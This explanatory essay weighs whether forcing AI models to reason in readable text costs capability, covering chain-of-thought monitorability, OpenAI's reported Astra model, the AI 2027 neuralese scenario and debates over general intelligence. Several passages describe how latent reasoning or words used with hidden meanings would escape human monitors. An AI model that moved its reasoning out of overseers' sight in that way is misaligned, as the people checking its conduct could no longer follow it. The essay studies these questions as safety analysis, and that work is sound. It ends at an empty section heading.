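# Would Human-Like Reasoning Slow Advanced AI, and Is General Intelligence Overrated?

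## What the two questions ask

In the first days of September 2026, AI safety researchers and OpenAI fell out over Astra, the company's new language model, which reportedly does somewhat more of its reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read and somewhat less in written words. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, said that the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation (how far it can think before it has to write something down) is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

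*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several critics worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow what the models were thinking. That fear assumes that unreadable reasoning gives models an advantage. One question, then, is whether AI systems lose capability when they must reason in ways that people can follow, or whether unfamiliar reasoning has drawbacks of its own. A separate question is whether broad general intelligence determines what an AI can do, or whether knowledge, specialisation, tools and institutions matter more. Both questions affect forecasts. If requiring readable reasoning makes AI less capable, developers who insist on it will progress more slowly. If breadth matters less than people assume, an AI could transform an industry, or do great harm,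 long before it could do everything a person can.

### How a language model reasons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers based on the text so far. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all leading models share this design, called the transformer, and the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in these models at around 100.

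Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings whenever a prediction is poor. The model picks up facts and grammar this way, and also habits of thinking, since some of the text shows people working through problems, including their false starts and second thoughts. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, for example by producing a correct answer.

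A model with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 successive processing steps between one token and the next, which is too few for a hard problem. A model can get around this limit with a chain of thought, text that it writes for itself while working towards an answer. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, which can then use a result from the last layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Greenblatt and Pachocki both co-authored, describes this text as working memory and points out that information in an ordinary transformer has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens can therefore extend the longest run of successive steps from about 100 to about 100,000.

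Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so the chain of thought doesn't have to be readable, or even in English. It is mostly readable anyway because pretraining gives the model a strong tendency to use words as people do. Korbak and colleagues warn that this tendency might weaken as developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning.

Latent reasoning, also called neuralese, does without a written chain of thought. The model carries its intermediate results forward as vectors, which people do not know how to read. Recurrent depth, which Astra reportedly uses, is a limited step in that direction. The model passes its vectors through some of its layers more than once before writing the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation, just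 as ordinary extra layers do. Every transformer does some hidden computation, so the issue is how much it does.

### What a capability tax measures

A capability tax is the performance an AI system loses when it must meet a constraint, or the extra compute (calculation during training or operation) needed to avoid that loss. The term is related to "alignment tax", which Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. The older term is broader. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided it into lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and the time needed to prepare a model for release. A capability tax excludes researchers' working hours and the time needed to prepare a model for release.

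It comes in two forms. Let F(C) be the score that an unconstrained system reaches with compute C, and H(C) the score of a system that must reason in a human-like way. The first form is the score lost at equal compute:

d = F(C) − H(C)

The second is the compute multiplier needed for an equal score, the number m for which

H(m × C) = F(C)

A constraint can lower a system's score only slightly and still require a large increase in compute to make up the loss. Suppose the unconstrained system scores 80 and the constrained one 76, a gap of d = 4 points, and the constrained system gains k points each time its compute doubles. Closing the gap then takes m = 2^(d/k) times the compute. If each doubling adds 4 points, the developer needs twice the compute, but if it adds 1 point, the developer needs 16 times as much. If the constrained system levels off at 78, no amount of compute closes the gap,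 so d still has a value but m does not.

Both forms appear in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a property of a model's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match the capability of a large model that thinks briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute for each answer. If the large model is given that extra compute to think longer, the smaller model scores slightly lower. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the lower score.

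### Four ways of being human-like

Whether a requirement to reason like a human would hinder an AI depends on which aspect of its reasoning must be human-like. Reasoning can be human-like in its concepts (the ideas it uses), its steps (the path from one thought to the next), its medium (the language or other form that carries it) or its conclusion. It can easily be human-like in some of these ways and not in others.

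In the second game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could have attacked his pawns with its queen. On move 37 it instead placed a bishop on e4, a quiet move that stifled Kasparov's counterplay. The choice looked so much like a strong human player's that Kasparov suspected human help. The conclusion was familiar, and so were many of the concepts, since Deep Blue judged positions by things like king safety and pawn structure, which its human builders had programmed in. But the steps were very unlike a human's, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

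Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by showing that if you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one, the result has a prime factor that is not on the list. A model with latent reasoning could in principle work through this argument in vectors, without writing a word. Its concepts, steps and conclusion would be Euclid's, and only the medium would be alien. There is already an intermediate case, in which the reasoning is written down but hard to read. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the full study behind OpenAI's article, reproduces a chain of thought in which a model seems to use the Chinese remainder theorem, a textbook result about division. The idea is old and human, but the text is hard to follow because it is muddled and never names the theorem.

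A reader can learn little from a conclusion about the concepts behind it. In one problem from the same study, a model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres in a laboratory although its average lifetime is only two millionths of a second. The answer is about 86 per cent of the speed of light. Experts listed three ways to reach it, which draw on different pieces of relativity theory, and the study tests whether a monitor can find one of them in the model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues assume that a model with the right answer used a known method. They consider it unlikely that the model used "alien or novel" concepts, though they grant that a future model might invent theorems of its own.

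Reasoning can also be human-like without being monitorable. Guan and colleagues observe that a monitor that knows no French learns nothing from a model that reasons honestly in French. A chain of thought in clear English can also omit the consideration that determined the answer. For this reason, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the text, separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer.

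The Astra dispute is about the medium in which models reason. Under a rule requiring them to do their long reasoning in text, models could still use unfamiliar ideas, provided they wrote them down. Limiting them to concepts people already have would be far stricter, and there is no reason to expect the two rules to slow AI equally.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

It can be true both that human-like reasoning limits an AI's capability and that alien reasoning does, and Astral Codex Ten argues for something close to each claim. Writing is a bottleneck because a model has to compress a vector of thousands of numbers into a word, then unpack the word before it can go on. But developers cannot yet train a transformer to loop silently until it has solved a problem, because the model learned how to think at length from human text and has no comparable examples to copy for thinking in vectors.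 A system might therefore gain from a few extra silent passes but become much less capable if it gave up writing altogether.

The second claim can be true only if training is imperfect. A perfectly trained system that was free to reason in any way could always choose the human way, so lifting the constraint would never lower its best score. But with the data and methods developers now have, a system that stops reasoning like a human may fail to find anything better. The claim could be true in 2026 and become false a few years later, once someone finds a better way to train latent reasoning.

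The two claims also need different experiments. To test the first, a researcher takes a system that reasons well in an unreadable way, makes it reason readably, and measures the drop in performance. To test the second, the researcher takes a system that reasons well in words, trains it or a close copy to work without them, and sees whether it gets worse. A poor score for an experimental latent model is evidence about the second claim, but little evidence of how much better a well-trained one could be.

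### What general intelligence means

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across many different kinds of task, including new ones. Published definitions differ on most parts of this description. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether they require a system to learn tasks or to do them straight away, and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition is at the wide end, requiring the ability to achieve goals in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. François Chollet's 2019 definition measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

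Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, called it "complete BS" on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. Hassabis's side answers that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each.

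Much of this dispute is about how much the word "general" should cover. Neither side denies that one person can learn plumbing, law and chess, or that a chess program can learn only chess. Breadth in this ordinary sense comes in degrees, and we can ask whether it is overrated without a stronger definition of "general".

Breadth is different from raw capability, which is how well a system performs on a given set of tasks, by whatever method. Two systems could get the same average on ten tests, one by scoring 70 on all of them and the other by scoring 100 on seven and zero on three. The second system is better for any job that needs only the seven skills it scored 100 on, but useless for a job that needs all ten.

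General intelligence is also different from the general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. The general factor describes a population of test-takers, so we can't use it to determine whether any single model can learn something new. If the AI models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in law, their scores will show a strong general factor, even if every one of those models is hopeless at some task that wasn't tested.

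Deep Blue played chess at a superhuman level, but it did not reason like a human and could do nothing else, so great capability requires neither human-like reasoning nor breadth. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) makes a similar point about far broader systems. He writes that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them. He adds that current methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are not. Together, these points describe a system that is very capable, uneven in its skills and not much like a person, though they are an insider's judgement rather than a measurement.

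Training also connects the two disputes. Pretraining on human text gives language models their readable habits of thought and much of their breadth. Heavy reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, could weaken both by making the chain of thought less like ordinary English and improving a few skills much faster than the rest. This unevenness also affects how much a capability tax would matter in practice. A tax on long chains of reasoning would hold back a system meant for mathematical research but might hardly affect one used mainly for its knowledge of case law.

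## Whether human-like reasoning is a handicap or an asset

Researchers were arguing that human-like methods hold AI back well before any language model had a chain of thought, and the argument does not depend on how a particular model works. It has four steps:

1. The methods that people use to solve problems are a small part of all the methods that could work.
2. Training selects methods by their results, whether or not people would recognise them.
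3. So the best methods that training finds will often be unfamiliar.
4. A developer who forbids unfamiliar methods will therefore get a less capable system.

Much of the support for the view that human methods are a small part of what is possible comes from biology. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog essay, lists some of the limits that shaped the human brain. A bigger head would not fit through the birth canal, and much smaller neurons would misfire. Evolution also selected for having children within a social group, where being liked can help more than being right. Nobody would impose these limits on a machine meant to do chemistry. But most of them concern the brain's size, speed and energy supply, and a faster brain that used the same methods would still reason like a human. The essay acknowledges that we know little about the specific algorithms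 people think with, so it can't establish how much better other algorithms would be.

*AGI Ruin* goes much further. In this list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky (2022), co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a powerful AI considers options that people do not and that its thoughts are not built from human concepts at all. He says that the thinking of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was very likely "incredibly alien", even if someone could interpret the numbers inside it. This was a conjecture, since nobody had decoded what GPT-3 was doing.

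History provides better evidence. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that occurred several times in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and a method that used search or learning with far more computation eventually overtook it. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants programmed in what they knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Similarly, early computer vision programs searched for edges and "generalized cylinders", but modern neural networks do much better without either.

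Sutton's lesson is about what programmers build in by hand, though, and language models learned their human-like habits from text, using the sort of general method he recommends. A chain of thought also turns extra computation into better answers, because the model can write more before answering. Requiring long reasoning to be in words therefore doesn't prevent a system from benefiting from more computation the way a hand-written theory of phonemes did. Sutton's closing argument is a stronger objection to readable reasoning. He wants agents that can discover as people can, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. If a model only recombined human habits of thought, his argument implies that it would do well for a while and then stop improving, even as computation grew.

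There is some direct evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't keep a model's reasoning readable to humans. David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that models write in a language of their own, switching between English, Chinese and other things, unless developers push them to stay readable. He added that a model might use English words to encode something other than their usual meaning. The mixed text may not work better, though, because a model's habits can change during training even when they don't affect its score.

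The weakest part of the argument is the inference that because human methods are a small share of all possible methods, they don't include the best one. If they were a millionth of the total, the chance that the best method was a human one would be one in a million only if a method's quality had nothing to do with whether people used it. But evolution, and later science and schooling, discarded many methods that failed. Several methods may also work equally well, and if people already know one of them, forbidding the others does no harm.

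Reasoning counts as human-like if a competent person can follow it, and following an argument is much easier than finding it. A good student can follow a proof that she would never have discovered. So a rule requiring readable reasoning still allows many methods that no human has ever used. *AGI Ruin* counters that any plan powerful enough to matter will exploit facts about the world that people don't know, so people will be unable to work out all its effects beforehand. That is a good reason to think that requiring people to foresee every effect of an AI's plans would severely limit what it can do. It is a weaker reason to think that requiring readable steps would do the same, since a person can follow every step of a plan and still fail to foresee where it leads.

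### A forecast date for the switch

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, with thousands of copies of its current model working as researchers, OpenBrain finds a way to add neuralese, a way of reasoning without words, to its next model. The scenario compares an ordinary language model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing things down to know what is going on a few minutes later. Such a person could slowly make progress in mathematics, but would do much better if they could remember.

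The forecasters believed that no leading company had yet adopted the technique, and guessed that this was because the performance gain was small relative to the loss in training efficiency. They expected the tradeoff to look much better by April 2027, as techniques improved and a larger share of training came after pretraining.

The scenario's forecasters thought it plausible that the events of 2027 would run up to about five times slower or faster, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median date for an AI that could do all of a company's coding by a year and a half. They also acknowledged that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make the story more optimistic. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a more sceptical forecast, predicts that models will still use written chains of thought in 2027.

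Astra does not settle whether human-like reasoning is a handicap or an asset. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that a model that loops each token through its layers still carries no more hidden information from one token to the next than an ordinary transformer does. *AI 2027*, by contrast, imagined a model that fed its last layer's vectors back to the early layers, token after token, as a continuous train of thought. OpenAI researchers say the company limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

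### How narrow the written channel is

The most common technical argument for neuralese is about bandwidth, the amount of information that a model can pass from one round of processing to the next. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the most that one token can carry is

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 10,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for

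10,000 × 16 = 160,000 bits

So the vector has room for about 9,600 times as much. *AI 2027*, which assumes a vector of several thousand numbers, puts the potential gain at more than 1,000 times. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 survey of the debate from the research group Aether, adds the engineer Eric Drexler's idea that it would be strange if the best language for a machine that can use such vectors consisted of symbols for human speech sounds.

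The arithmetic is right, but both figures are upper limits. When a model has worked out that 17 × 23 = 391, it only needs to carry forward one number below a thousand, which takes about 10 bits. The other 159,990 bits might hold something useful, or they might hold duplicates and noise. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* cites evidence that a model's richest description of the things in its text forms about halfway through its layers. By the last layers, the model has turned that description into a representation of the next word, which uses only part of the earlier information. A vector taken from the last layers may therefore contain much less information than its size suggests. A token also usually carries less than its maximum. A choice between four equally likely words carries only 2 bits, and a word the model was certain to write carries none.

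The comparison also leaves out information that carries over from one round to the next in addition to the token. A mechanism called attention lets a transformer use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens. Suppose a model with 100 layers reaches an intermediate result at layer 60 while processing one token. When it processes the next token, only layers 61 to 100 can read that result directly as a vector. If the result emerges only at layer 100, no layer can read it in the next round, and the model has to write it down.

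*AI 2027* acknowledges this. The bottleneck therefore limits how many steps in a row a model can take without writing, much more than it limits how much the model can remember. A written word may only need to carry the model's decision to the early layers, while the detail stays available to the later layers through attention.

Developers could also let models pass more information from one step to the next while still using text. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* proposes turning each output vector into several tokens instead of one. Ten tokens could carry up to 166 bits. Matching the vector's full capacity would take about 9,600 tokens at every step, which is impractical, but it would also be unnecessary if a few hundred bits held all the useful information.

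The bandwidth argument still applies, but only to reasoning in which each step depends on the one before and the intermediate state is large and hard to put into words, such as rotating a complicated shape or keeping forty half-weighed possibilities in play. Using words probably does slow a model down on such problems. Experiments are needed to measure how often these problems come up and how much they reduce performance, and the ratio of 9,600 to 1 is not an estimate of either.

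### What words are good for

Human-like reasoning may be an asset because models learn to reason from human text and have no comparable examples of thinking in vectors. A developer could retrain a model that already reasons in words to reason in vectors, but *13 Arguments* points out that the retraining might cost more than the new model would save. Any useful system must also produce essays, emails and code. A model that thinks in vectors would have to translate its thoughts into these forms, unless they were already close to human language, in which case it would gain less from using vectors.

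Yudkowsky replies, also in *AGI Ruin*, that words are only a trace of human thought. He argued that the underlying processes never appear in text, so a system cannot learn them by imitation, and he thought it probably impossible to train a powerful AI entirely on human words. Some self-reports support this. Albert Einstein, in a letter that *13 Arguments* quotes, said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, which worked with signs and more or less clear images, and some people report having no inner monologue at all. But developers don't train today's reasoning models entirely by imitation. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn by trial and error which written steps lead to right answers, so text can be a good starting point even if it leaves out most of its writers' thinking.

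Most people also write things down when a problem gets hard, even if their first idea came without words, partly because writing makes mistakes easier to catch. *The Case Against Continuous Chain-of-Thought (Neuralese)* explains this with old telephone networks. An analogue relay passes on noise along with the signal, so noise builds up from one relay to the next. A digital relay identifies the symbol that was sent and transmits a clean copy. Small errors in a model's vector disappear in the same way when the model chooses a token.

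A simple calculation shows why this might matter in long reasoning. Suppose that every silent step adds an error of 1 per cent of the message's size, in a random direction, and that later steps neither shrink nor magnify the errors. The total error then grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10 per cent after 100 steps and about 32 per cent after 1,000. If the errors all pointed the same way, the total would reach 100 per cent after only 100 steps. With tokens, an error of 1 per cent usually vanishes at once. An occasional larger error makes the model choose the wrong word, but the mistake then appears in the text, and the model can go back and try another word.

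The calculation assumes that a model reasoning without text can't correct its own errors, which may be false. Training could teach a network to pull slightly wrong vectors back towards a limited set of stable ones. But that set would be something like an internal vocabulary, and *13 Arguments* observes that there would then be less to gain from giving up the written one. The essay against neuralese proposes forcing models to develop a compact language of perhaps 500 symbols, so it isn't defending English in particular. Such a language would keep the error correction but be hard for people to read. The argument from error correction therefore supports discrete symbols, but it supports human-readable ones only as long as human text is the best source of training.

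Written reasoning can also improve the next model. One reader of *13 Arguments* suggested that a model could find where its own chain of thought went wrong, insert a correction, continue from there, and then train on the edited version if the result was better. The reader admitted this was speculative, and a model that reasons in vectors instead of text might learn to examine those too. Developers already use readable reasoning in simpler ways. They read it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and OpenAI trains models on written examples of reasoning about its safety rules.

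Another advantage of words is that people and almost all other systems can use them. A model can put a line of its reasoning into a search engine, run it as code or send it to a colleague. This advantage may not last between AI systems. *Communicating Activations* describes a technique in which one model pauses at an intermediate layer and combines its activation vector with one from another model, which passes on more information with less computation than a conversation in text. But the technique requires access to the internals of both models, so it doesn't work with people or with ordinary software such as compilers.

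The most practical argument for reasoning in words is that long silent reasoning is hard to train. In pretraining, the text is known in advance, so a transformer can process every token of a passage at the same time. For the sentence "This is an example", it can learn to predict "an" without waiting for its own prediction of "is". This no longer works if each step depends on a vector from the step before, because the model has to compute that vector first. A passage of 1,000 tokens then takes 1,000 steps in sequence, and most of an expensive chip sits idle. Researchers have also known since the 1990s that training becomes unstable when a network feeds its own output back into itself many times.

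This obstacle is getting smaller. Reinforcement learning gives a text-based model no such head start, since the model has to write its answer one token at a time anyway. According to *13 Arguments*, companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for everything after it, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 implied that the two were about equal. If that trend continues, a growing share of training computation will go to stages in which silent reasoning has no special disadvantage.

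### Trust as part of performance

A test score doesn't measure whether anyone will act on the answers. Suppose one system answers 95 per cent of a hospital's questions correctly and another answers 90 per cent, but doctors can follow only the second system's reasoning. If they act on 40 per cent of the first system's answers and 80 per cent of the second's, and each system is as accurate on those answers as it is overall, then for every 100 questions they use 38 correct answers from the first and 72 from the second. These numbers are invented, but a difference in trust can easily outweigh a small difference in ability.

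Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that being more capable can be a drawback when others have to trust you. A promise is easier to trust from someone who could not bring themselves to break it. People trust each other partly because their faces reveal what they would otherwise hide, and they tend to fear those who can control every expression. An extremely capable AI might be a less attractive accountant than a human if you can be sure only of the human's inability to hack your accounts. Grace knows of no case in which a creature alone in the universe would be better off less capable, so all of these advantages of being limited come from dealing with others.

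She is writing about capability in general, but a model that can't do its hard thinking without writing it down is much like a person who can't keep a straight face. The limit can earn trust, though, only if other people can confirm that it exists and will last. This is one reason Greenblatt's complaint about Astra, quoted in *How concerned should we be*, was partly about whether OpenAI could increase the number of loops with trivial effort. If it could, the low number today is little evidence of how the model will reason next year.

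People can trust something without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years because they trusted its record, and John Vane didn't explain how it works until 1971. People already rely on navigation apps and chess programs in the same way. Readable reasoning matters more where there is no long record, or where a rare failure would be disastrous.

A company also may not get the full benefit of being trustworthy. Customers pay for explanations that help them, but an accident with a powerful AI system could hurt people who aren't customers. *13 Arguments* doubts that companies would stick with readable reasoning for long if silent models were much more capable. The trust argument is therefore a better reason to think readable reasoning is valuable than to think developers will keep it.

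### Whether capable minds arrive at the same concepts

If every capable mind ended up with roughly the same concepts, much of the handicap view would be wrong, because the best concepts for an AI to use would be ones that people already have or could easily learn. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, set out a version of this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about it that affects anything at a distance. Wentworth hypothesises that most of the world can be summarised this way, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide range of other minds would learn them too. On this view, "tree" and "temperature" are features of the world that any good learner would pick out.

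Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related claim about neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They gave two networks the same items and checked whether both placed each item near the same neighbours. Vision models that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than weak ones did. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely, although the language models had been trained on text and the vision models on images. Huh and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and suggested that this happens because the more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations work for all of them.

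Some of Yudkowsky's own list also supports this view. He writes that there is something like a single right answer to what the world is like, and that reality "hits back" at a mind whose predictions are wrong. But two minds can make the same predictions using different concepts. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues described the atom with tables of numbers called matrices, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger described it with waves. The two theories made the same predictions, and Schrödinger soon showed how they were connected, but many physicists found the waves far easier to think with. An AI could likewise be right about everything people are right about and still think in concepts that people find very hard to use.

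The evidence also has gaps. On Huh and colleagues' measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the resemblance between language and vision models reached only about 0.16. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot still to explain. Developers also give these networks similar designs and train them on pictures and text that people chose to produce, so some of the resemblance may come from the data and designs rather than from the world. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's hypothesis in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and found that several of its main claims still lacked theoretical support.

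Image classifiers are one known exception. They pick up faint patterns in pictures that people cannot see, and they become less accurate when researchers remove those patterns. The patterns are real and useful, so a learner that has different senses or can study the data for longer may well find regularities that people have missed. Even if all advanced networks converged on the same concepts, those concepts might include many of these regularities.

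An unfamiliar concept can become familiar, however. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an air conditioner shown to someone from the thirteenth century, who could examine the whole design and still not understand why cold air came out, because the machine relies on physics that nobody then knew. Teenagers now learn that physics at school. If most of an AI's new concepts are like this, a rule that its reasoning be readable would mean that it had to explain them, which takes some time and effort but rules out very little. The rule would be a serious handicap if the best concepts had no short explanation, like a pattern spread across 10,000 numbers with no simpler description. Convergence makes that less likely for everyday concepts, but it is much less reassuring about subjects in which people have few good concepts to begin with.

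### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree first about how much readable reasoning handicaps current models. No company is known to have replaced its written chains of thought. People who see readable reasoning as a handicap can explain this as a temporary result of how companies train their models, while their opponents see it as a sign that words work well. *13 Arguments* reports that in 2025 a prediction market gave a 47 per cent chance that the first AI systems to transform the world would reason mainly in text. Since both explanations fit what companies have done so far, measuring how much readable reasoning limits existing models would help more than further argument.

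A small handicap today could still become a large one. Sutton's history suggests that it will, since human-centred methods tended to do well early and then level off. Longer reasoning would also push more information through the narrow channel from late layers to early ones. But it would give errors in silent reasoning more time to build up, which makes reasoning in words more valuable. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger as tasks get longer. The answer depends largely on whether someone finds a way to keep silent reasoning stable for thousands of steps.

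The handicap view also gets much of its appeal from games, where programs have found strong moves by methods no human would use. But in chess or Go, the rules never change, a program can play millions of games against itself, and the result shows at once which ideas were good, so people can tell that an unfamiliar method works without understanding it. Some other fields are partly like this, including mathematics with computer-checked proofs and much of programming. Medicine mostly isn't, because a new treatment for ageing found by alien reasoning would need the same clinical trials as any other, and those could take decades. Doctors can run only a few trials of that length, and an argument they can follow is one of the few things that can help them choose which treatments to test.

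## Whether general intelligence is decisive or overrated

A clinical trial takes years no matter how an AI reasons or how intelligent it is. People also disagree about how much an increase in general intelligence could achieve in a world full of limits like that. Both sides start from the fact that humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, but only humans have been to the Moon. Some conclude that a fairly small change in general intelligence can change almost everything. Others think humans owe most of their power to knowledge built up over many generations, and that a human brain on its own is not very impressive.

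### One ability for every field

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. Optimisation here means steering events towards outcomes that rank high by some standard, as Deep Blue steered chess games towards wins. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. If every field uses the same ability to learn and reason, improving that ability improves performance in all of them.

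The comparison with apes gives some idea of how much such an improvement could matter. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between them lies in their algorithms, the methods by which they process information. His reason is that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain were enough to produce a human, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner.

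He also argues that there was still plenty to gain from more thinking. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, later generations would keep the saving and have smaller brains. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, when lamps become cheaper to run, people may use so many more that their total spending on lighting goes up.

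This is good evidence against the idea that every step up in intelligence requires a vastly larger brain. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, it shows very little about how much intelligence a given improvement adds. It also doesn't show whether the improvement was general, since natural selection would have enlarged the brain in the same way if the extra tissue had been useful only for language and social life.

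### Whether there is a threshold

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a blog essay, makes the stronger claim that general intelligence is all or nothing, and that a system without it can't do transformative intellectual work. The essay compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability of a machine to run any program that any computer can run. A machine needs only a few simple features to have this ability, but if it lacks one of them, no amount of speed can make up for it.

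According to the essay, the equivalent feature of minds is the ability to build a model of anything, including things nobody has encountered before. People do this by abstraction. For example, they treat a mass of traders as a market and reason about it using rules that have little to do with any one trader. The essay argues that any mind in a world much larger than itself needs this ability, because it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will have to understand.

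The essay attributes language models' wide range of abilities to a huge stock of ready-made methods. If you tell a model that a made-up word, "vulpnftj", equals −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2, even though it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. According to the essay, training has already given the model a template for equations, with a blank for the variable's name, and similar templates for philosophy, physics and other subjects. But the model can't make a new template when none of the old ones fits.

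Yudkowsky shares much of the essay's pessimism about AI, but his 2013 report contains a good objection to the analogy with Turing-completeness. Someone who can't learn linear algebra could in principle use an endless paper tape to simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could do the same, so this ability can't be what separates people from mice. Understanding a subject depends on having suitable ways to represent it, or being able to form them quickly. People can do this for many subjects but not all, so Yudkowsky prefers to call human intelligence "significantly more generally applicable" than a chimpanzee's. That is a difference of degree, although he thinks our ancestors crossed some thresholds along the way.

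The essay also predicted that research assistants without general intelligence would produce nothing useful. Pachocki now reports that reasoning models carry out research projects and are starting to push the boundaries of science. If he is right, either these models have already crossed the threshold without the sharp jump the essay predicted, or systems below it can do valuable research. The essay does allow for a "weak" general intelligence that looks from outside like a very good set of templates. But it concedes that in the grey area between a system that writes gibberish and one that takes over the world, behaviour won't reveal whether general intelligence is present. This makes the threshold very hard to test for.

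### The cultural explanation

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that people do so well because they copy methods that earlier generations improved bit by bit, and that they are not very good at working out how to survive by themselves. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They learned from the local people that they could eat a fern called nardoo. They were as intelligent as anyone, but they lacked the local knowledge and seem not to have prepared the fern in the way that makes it safe. They grew weaker as they ate it, and both died.

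People often follow such methods without knowing why they work. In parts of the Amazon, families spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. A shorter process removes the bitter taste but leaves enough poison to cause illness years later. A clever person who tried dropping steps might well conclude that most of the work was pointless. Henrich thinks that much of what looks like human intelligence is stored in traditions like this one, and that no individual could recreate it.

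If he is right, the difference between humans and chimpanzees is weaker evidence of what a better brain can do. Yudkowsky considers a simple model in which a hundred million minds can't pass on anything they learn, and a thousand others can pass on 1 per cent of it. The thousand could achieve more, because their knowledge accumulates. Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent might then add much less than the first 1 per cent did. If language took humanity from nothing to 1 per cent, that gain can happen only once, and we could not expect an AI to pull ahead of us the way we pulled ahead of chimpanzees.

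### Testing children and apes

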